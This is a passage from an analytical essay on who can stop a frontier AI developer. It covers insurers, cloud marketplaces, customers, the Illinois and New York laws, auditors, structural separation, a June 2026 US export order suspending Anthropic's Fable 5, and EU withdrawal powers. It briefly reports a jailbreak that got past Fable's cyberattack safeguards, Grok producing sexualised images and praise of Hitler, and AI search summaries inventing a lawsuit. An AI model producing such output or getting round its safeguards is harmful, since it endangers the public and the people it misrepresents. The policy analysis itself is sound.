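Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover security failures caused by AI, although often with low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). A policy with a general limit of $5 million might pay only up to $500,000 for an AI claim. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

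An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He was more worried about a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Insurance works because most customers don't have an accident in the same year, but a faulty model could harm customers all over the world on the same day.

"The coverage gap" argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. Insurers have done something like this in computer security, where many will not cover a business that lacks basic protections. To do the same for AI developers, they would have to tell careful ones from careless ones and charge them different prices. The new exclusions apply to generative AI whoever made it, so a developer gains nothing under them by testing its models more thoroughly.

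### Can a developer operate without insurance?

Insurers can stop a developer by refusing cover only if the developer needs insurance to operate. No American or European law appears to require liability insurance for training or releasing a large AI model. An international convention does require it for ships carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, and American nuclear plants must have financial cover to keep their licences. Contracts can also require insurance. Business customers commonly ask software suppliers to insure against data breaches, and lenders want cover for the buildings they finance. Insurers still accept these ordinary risks, and no developer is known to have promised anyone to insure against a catastrophe caused by its models.

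Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could provide enough cover for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company still went ahead with the share sale.

A rich developer can insure itself against smaller losses. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money for losses beyond that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was using some of its own money for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Google can insure itself even more easily. A Minnesota solar company is suing it for more than $110 million, saying that Google's AI search summaries invented a government lawsuit against the company. Google's parent, Alphabet,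 generates that much cash from its operations in about six hours.

A developer cannot cover a loss larger than everything it owns, but it may still have little reason to buy insurance against one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that its developer could pay at most $250 billion before going bankrupt. An insurer able to cover the whole loss would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. Without insurance, the developer's expected cost is only $250 million a year, because the victims bear the rest, so it saves at least $750 million a year on average by going uninsured.

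The exclusions are more likely to affect developers through their customers. A hospital whose liability policy excludes AI may delay buying an AI system or limit what staff can use it for.

### Cloud marketplaces and app stores

In the first half of 2026, customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion. The share was 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Using their existing cloud accounts saves these customers from negotiating with another supplier.

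If one of the three cloud companies stopped selling Claude, its customers could still buy it from Anthropic or the other two. Some would switch to another model because that was easier, so Anthropic would lose sales, but it would keep its models and the computers that run them. The cloud company would lose its fee. The fees Anthropic pays distributors, including these three, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, so all three have a good reason to keep selling Claude.

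Google depends far less on such partners, because it owns most of Gemini's routes to users. It does pay browser makers, phone companies and mobile networks to direct people to its search engine. Any of these companies could end its agreement over a dangerous model, but it would lose the payments, and its customers could still visit Google's website.

App stores matter more to developers with many consumers on phones, such as OpenAI, than to Anthropic, which earns about four-fifths of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage. Apple got Parler to moderate its app more strictly, but Apple and Google have been less willing to act against AI developers. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, three American senators asked both companies to remove it, but both kept it in their stores. Grok's developer did restrict the image tool, but several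 governments were also threatening action.

### When customers refuse

Customers can refuse more easily than anyone else in the supply chain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while Google Cloud had $513.9 billion, some of it from Anthropic.

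Each customer accounts for a small part of an AI developer's demand, and another is usually waiting. If a bank stopped using Claude, Anthropic could serve someone else with the same chips. A refusal would do more damage if the developer had spare computing capacity or if many large customers left together.

Customers do leave over problems that affect them. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI. In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers pasted confidential code into it. Other large companies also imposed limits, and that August OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT with a promise not to train on customers' data. These restrictions probably helped change the service's terms, but they did not stop OpenAI from training or releasing a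 model.

No large buyer is widely known to have permanently given up a leading model because it thought the model was dangerous to the public. The closest case may be the American government's purchasing agency, which reportedly dropped a planned agreement for Grok in the summer of 2025 after the model praised Hitler on X. The agency signed an agreement with Grok's developer that September.

The best-known refusal by a large buyer happened because a developer was too restrictive. In early 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, so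 the dispute did not noticeably slow its business. The dispute also showed that a large buyer may use its power to weaken a developer's safety rules.

Most customers have little reason to refuse a model over dangers to other people. A company that uses Claude to write software benefits directly, while the victims of a cyberattack by the same model may be strangers in another country. Even a customer who cared about those strangers would usually know only what the developer and its evaluators had published. And if a developer used a dangerous model only for its own research, customers would have no chance to refuse it.

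## Can law create a gate that ownership does not open?

A law can apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research, even though customers cannot refuse such a model. Lawmakers could regulate large training runs wherever they take place, make every developer hire an outside auditor, or separate the companies that own data centres from those that build models. The state could also stop a dangerous model, as the United States briefly did in June 2026.

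### Duties on computing, whoever owns it

A law that covers only sales of computing power would miss developers that supply their own. Heim and colleagues therefore count firms such as Meta, which uses most of its computing power itself, as compute providers. They write that an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by classifying its usage as internal.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is based on training rather than selling. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training on the same model. The heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so Google could not avoid them by moving Gemini into a small subsidiary.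 The definitions do not depend on who owns the chips, so a developer cannot escape the duties by building its own data centre.

An integrated developer's compliance is harder to check. Amazon's bills show roughly how much computing Anthropic uses when it trains a model on Amazon's machines, but only Google has such records when it trains Gemini in its own data centres. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. State officials therefore see only what the developer chose to assess and write down.

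A regulator could compare a developer's reports with other companies' records. Broadcom, for example, knows how many TPUs it has supplied, and the number of chips limits how much computing Google can do. But this check is crude for a very large fleet. A million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of top speed, perform about 10²⁷ operations a month. An unreported training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy only a tenth of that fleet for a month, which an outsider could mistake for extra customer demand.

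Inspectors inside the data centres would do better. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither President Biden's executive order nor the European Union's planned AI Act had developed practical means such as random spot checks. Suppose the company has ten clusters, and each month inspectors open the full records of one chosen at random. If a forbidden run occupies one cluster for six months, they have a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of opening that cluster's records during the run. Inspecting two clusters a month raises the chance to 74 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run and that nobody has altered the records, which the developer's own engineers keep.

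Those engineers could report the run themselves, but the Illinois Act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who just keeps a cluster running might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Audits without a veto

Most existing rules rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit from an independent third party, starting in January 2028. It modelled much of its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but neither requires such an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

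The developer picks the auditor and pays for the work. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns. It is less clear whether they would rule out a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Any auditor may also soften its report in the hope of being hired again the next year.

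The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore get a good report while releasing a dangerous model. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

If the auditor finds violations, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general can sue. The Illinois General Assembly capped the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gave private citizens no right to sue under the Act. In the cost-of-avoidance model, a month's delay costs a developer $1 billion, so the maximum first penalty equals the cost of about 43 minutes of delay.

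California lawmakers have considered two other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could choose among them, and a certificate would give it a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The developer could also release a model without a certificate, but would then lack that defence. AB 1405 would set up a register of AI auditors and limit their conflicts of interest, but would not require developers to hire one.

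New York came closer to an outright ban. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from releasing a model if its release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents.

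The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to bring in qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with two main exceptions: when the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, and when the developer searches early and publicly but finds nobody suitable. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each developer decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

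*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to check each developer's controls and report to an independent committee of the developer's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Google signed, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

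| Measure | Who picks and pays the outsider? | Does a bad finding block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The developer | No, but the state can seek a fine |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from a state-approved list | No, but the developer loses a legal defence |
| AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | No |
| RAISE Act | Nobody, since it requires no outsider | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Only if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
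| White House accord | The developer | No, but a board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

Google can't avoid any of these measures by owning chips and data centres. But the measures don't give an outsider the power to stop Google either, because none of them requires a signature like the one in the cost-of-avoidance model.

A legislature could change who picks the auditor without changing much else. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limits, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Illinois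 already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it could pay auditors in a similar way. But judging an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, and repeat tests would be less conclusive.

Giving the auditor a veto would be a bigger step. A single office that had to approve every frontier model might be slow. Its officials would get the blame if they approved a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice if they wrongly held back a useful one. They might also come to rely on each developer to understand its models, as the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing to understand its aircraft.

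### Splitting computers from models

Lawmakers could instead try to make Google depend on an outside supplier again by forcing it to separate its data centres from Google DeepMind. One precedent is from 1906, when Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over their competitors'.

Competition authorities have studied the ties between cloud companies and AI developers, but mostly for their effect on prices and rivals. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' revenue or profits, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners'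 computing. The staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Google's partnership with Anthropic or Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as mergers. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not control. These findings give little support for a break-up, although they did not address whether a supplier could stop a dangerous project.

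Separation can also make AI more expensive, because the computing company and the developer each add a margin. Economists call this double marginalisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of AI service needs $20 of computing, and that customers would buy 100 units if the service were free, and one fewer for each dollar of the price. A company that owns both the computers and the only model earns the most profit by charging $60 a unit. It sells 40 units and makes a profit of $1,600. If it is split into a computing company and a developer, neither with any competitors, the computing company earns the most by charging the developer $60 a unit, and the developer then charges customers $80. They sell only 20 units and make a combined profit of $1,200, while customers pay a third more per unit.

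The problem goes away if several computing companies compete until the developer pays only $20. But the developer could then switch to another company if one refused to serve it. So separation does the least economic damage where there are many suppliers, which is also where one supplier's refusal does the least to stop a developer.

Google would also lose some of its technical advantages in a separation, because its chip designers and model builders can plan together years ahead. An independent DeepMind could try to write that cooperation into a contract, but the hold-up problem would return. DeepMind would probably also sign long contracts like Anthropic's. An outsider could then cut off DeepMind's computing, but would have as little reason to do so as Amazon has to cut off Anthropic's.

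### Equal treatment for rivals

A milder rule would let Google keep its data centres but require it to treat other customers as it treats itself. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes this for companies that sell access to their models. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar users in price, speed or quality, and its own products would count as users. The paper's main example is Anthropic's decision to cut back service to Windsurf, which competed with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

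A provider can discriminate against a rival much less visibly than by closing its account. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, worry that it could make the rival's requests a little slower or less reliable. They would have auditors send repeated requests and compare the results with the service that the provider's own products get. If the gap in the slowest response times stayed above 15 per cent over seven days, for instance, the provider would need a documented, objective reason. It may have one, since its own product can be faster simply because it runs in the same building as the model. They would apply the duty only to providers on which many other businesses depend.

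Such a rule would probably need a new law, because American courts have been reluctant to make companies deal with their competitors since a 2004 Supreme Court decision about the telephone company Verizon.

Both proposals concern finished models. Extending an equal-treatment rule to computing would have one clear benefit for safety. If Google closed Meta's account over a training run, it would have to refuse DeepMind computing for a similar run. It would also need to state its reasons in advance, and outsiders could more easily tell a real safety concern from an excuse to hurt a rival.

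The rule could also discourage refusals. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may have legitimate reasons to turn away a customer, such as terrorism or crime. But a cloud company that refused a developer over an uncertain danger might have to defend that choice in court, so serving everyone would be safer for the company. Google could also obey the rule by letting both Meta and DeepMind go ahead.

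### The order that switched off Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a model without the help of any supplier. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. It had also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (The National Law Review, 2026), the order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

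The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

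CNN identified Amazon as the partner that found the jailbreak, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). If so, one of Anthropic's main suppliers and shareholders found a fault and reported it to the government, which was worried by it. Amazon still did not refuse to serve Anthropic. Its cloud business removed the two models only when Anthropic asked it to, so that Anthropic could obey the government's order, according to a Reuters report cited in The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why*.

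Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In the same period, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

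The order would have worked just as well against Google, because it was addressed to the developer, and owning every chip and data centre involved would have been no defence. The penalty for defying it would also have been much harsher than a fine under the Illinois Act. Under the 2018 law on export controls, a person who wilfully breaks them can be imprisoned for up to twenty years, so managers could not treat the penalty as a business expense.

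Yet the order did not affect most of what Anthropic does with its models. It did not forbid training, and it allowed American employees to keep using Fable and Mythos. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's compliance suggests that export controls can work without physical chokepoints when a company runs a model on its own servers, because the company can switch it off for everyone in an evening. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the controls can work only where there are such chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers that inspectors can track. That argument does hold once a developer has published a model's weights.

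### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it was free to do before. The department does not consult the public before sending one. According to Just Security, it had regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department's under secretary for export controls told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

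It is doubtful whether export law covers the use of a model at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a Fable user receives only an answer to a question, not the model's weights or source code, and that the government has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, although the regulation it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries. Rozenshtein suggests that someone who asked Fable for dangerous technical information might receive controlled technology in the answer, but the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

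At least one company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The next developer to receive such a letter might fight it in court, and a company as rich as Google could afford to.

A government can also block a model for bad reasons. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar skills. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that Anthropic said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments", but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Rozenshtein likewise argues that Congress must set standards and a procedure if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

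Ten days before the order, the administration had created a gentler procedure that let developers volunteer a model for up to a month of national-security checks before release. The government has not published the detailed rules, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a report that they limit access to the model by the developer's own employees during the review. If so, this is an unusual attempt to control internal use, which the June order hardly regulated. But a developer can avoid the limits by not volunteering.

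### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market.

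The Commission chooses these experts, so they do not have to please the developer. Google cannot avoid the Commission by supplying its own computing, because the rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its fine could reach about $12 billion. That would be enough to stop the $10 billion project in the cost-of-avoidance model if the developer were sure it would have to pay.

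The AI Act deals mainly with models that reach the market. Its preamble generally excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that used a dangerous model only to speed up its own research could fall within that exception. Google could also keep a disputed model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. It would lose European customers, but the Commission could not stop it from continuing to train the model in Oklahoma.

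The Commission has had these powers only since August, and it might hesitate to use them against one of America's largest companies if Washington threatened to retaliate over trade.

### Is a required gatekeeper just another regulator?

One could object that a gatekeeper created by law is just a regulator. If an auditor can stop Google only because the state will punish Google for ignoring it, then the state is what stops Google, and it could give the order without the auditor.

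The objection is right that an AI auditor's power comes from the government. Apple could keep Parler off iPhones without any help from a court, whereas an auditor's refusal has no effect unless prosecutors are willing to enforce it. A government that is weak or friendly to AI developers would therefore weaken the auditor.

But it makes a practical difference whether the developer has to wait for permission or the government has to step in. In June 2026, the public was already using Fable by the time officials had heard about the jailbreak, decided it was serious and written a letter. If the law had required approval, Anthropic could not have released the model until officials gave it, and an official who was unsure or short of staff would have delayed the release by doing nothing. An approval requirement favours caution, but it also delays safe models.

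A private auditor may also know things that a regulator does not. METR's staff have desks at Anthropic, and few government offices could hire such people quickly. Governments already rely on outside accountants to check listed companies. A state could let a private auditor inspect the developer but keep the final decision, much as Dario Amodei proposed in June. The government would then be the gatekeeper, using information from the auditor.

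### Would it be enough to sue?

A second objection is that a rich, integrated company hardly needs a gatekeeper, because the threat of paying for any damage will make it careful. Kraakman wanted gatekeepers only where penalties on the wrongdoer fail, and those penalties should fail less often against Google than against a start-up, because Google could pay for a great deal of damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra safety work costs $300 million and lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The work prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is worth doing. A company that could pay the full trillion would do it, because it would save that $1 billion in expected compensation, but a start-up that could pay at most $10 billion would save only $10 million and would skip it. The objection is correct up to this point.

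The result changes if victims often cannot prove who harmed them. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, they may not know which model the attacker used, and the developer may hold the only records. If victims could win only one case in five, the rich company would save only $200 million by being careful, so it too would skip the work. Courts could in theory make up for the cases they miss by awarding five times the damage, but that would be $5 trillion, and the company could pay only $1 trillion.

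Even a company that is certain to be caught may have too little reason to prevent a harm that would cost more than it could pay. If $2 billion of safety work would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the work is worth $10 billion to the public. But it would save a company worth $1 trillion at most $1 billion, because the company can lose no more than it owns, so the company would refuse to do the work. A parent company can put even less at stake by placing a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, since courts seldom make shareholders pay a subsidiary's debts.

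Liability still works better than advance approval for many ordinary harms. If Google's search summaries defame a business, the business can usually find the false statement, identify Google as the source and collect damages. Requiring an official to approve every change to the summaries would be slow and would probably prevent fewer mistakes. The threat of prison can also deter managers when the company can't pay damages, but a prosecutor has to find out what they did.

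Integration makes liability harder to prove, because investigators cannot ask an outside cloud company for the records. An integrated developer is more likely to be able to pay for the damage it causes, but it also controls more of the evidence that could be used to hold it liable.
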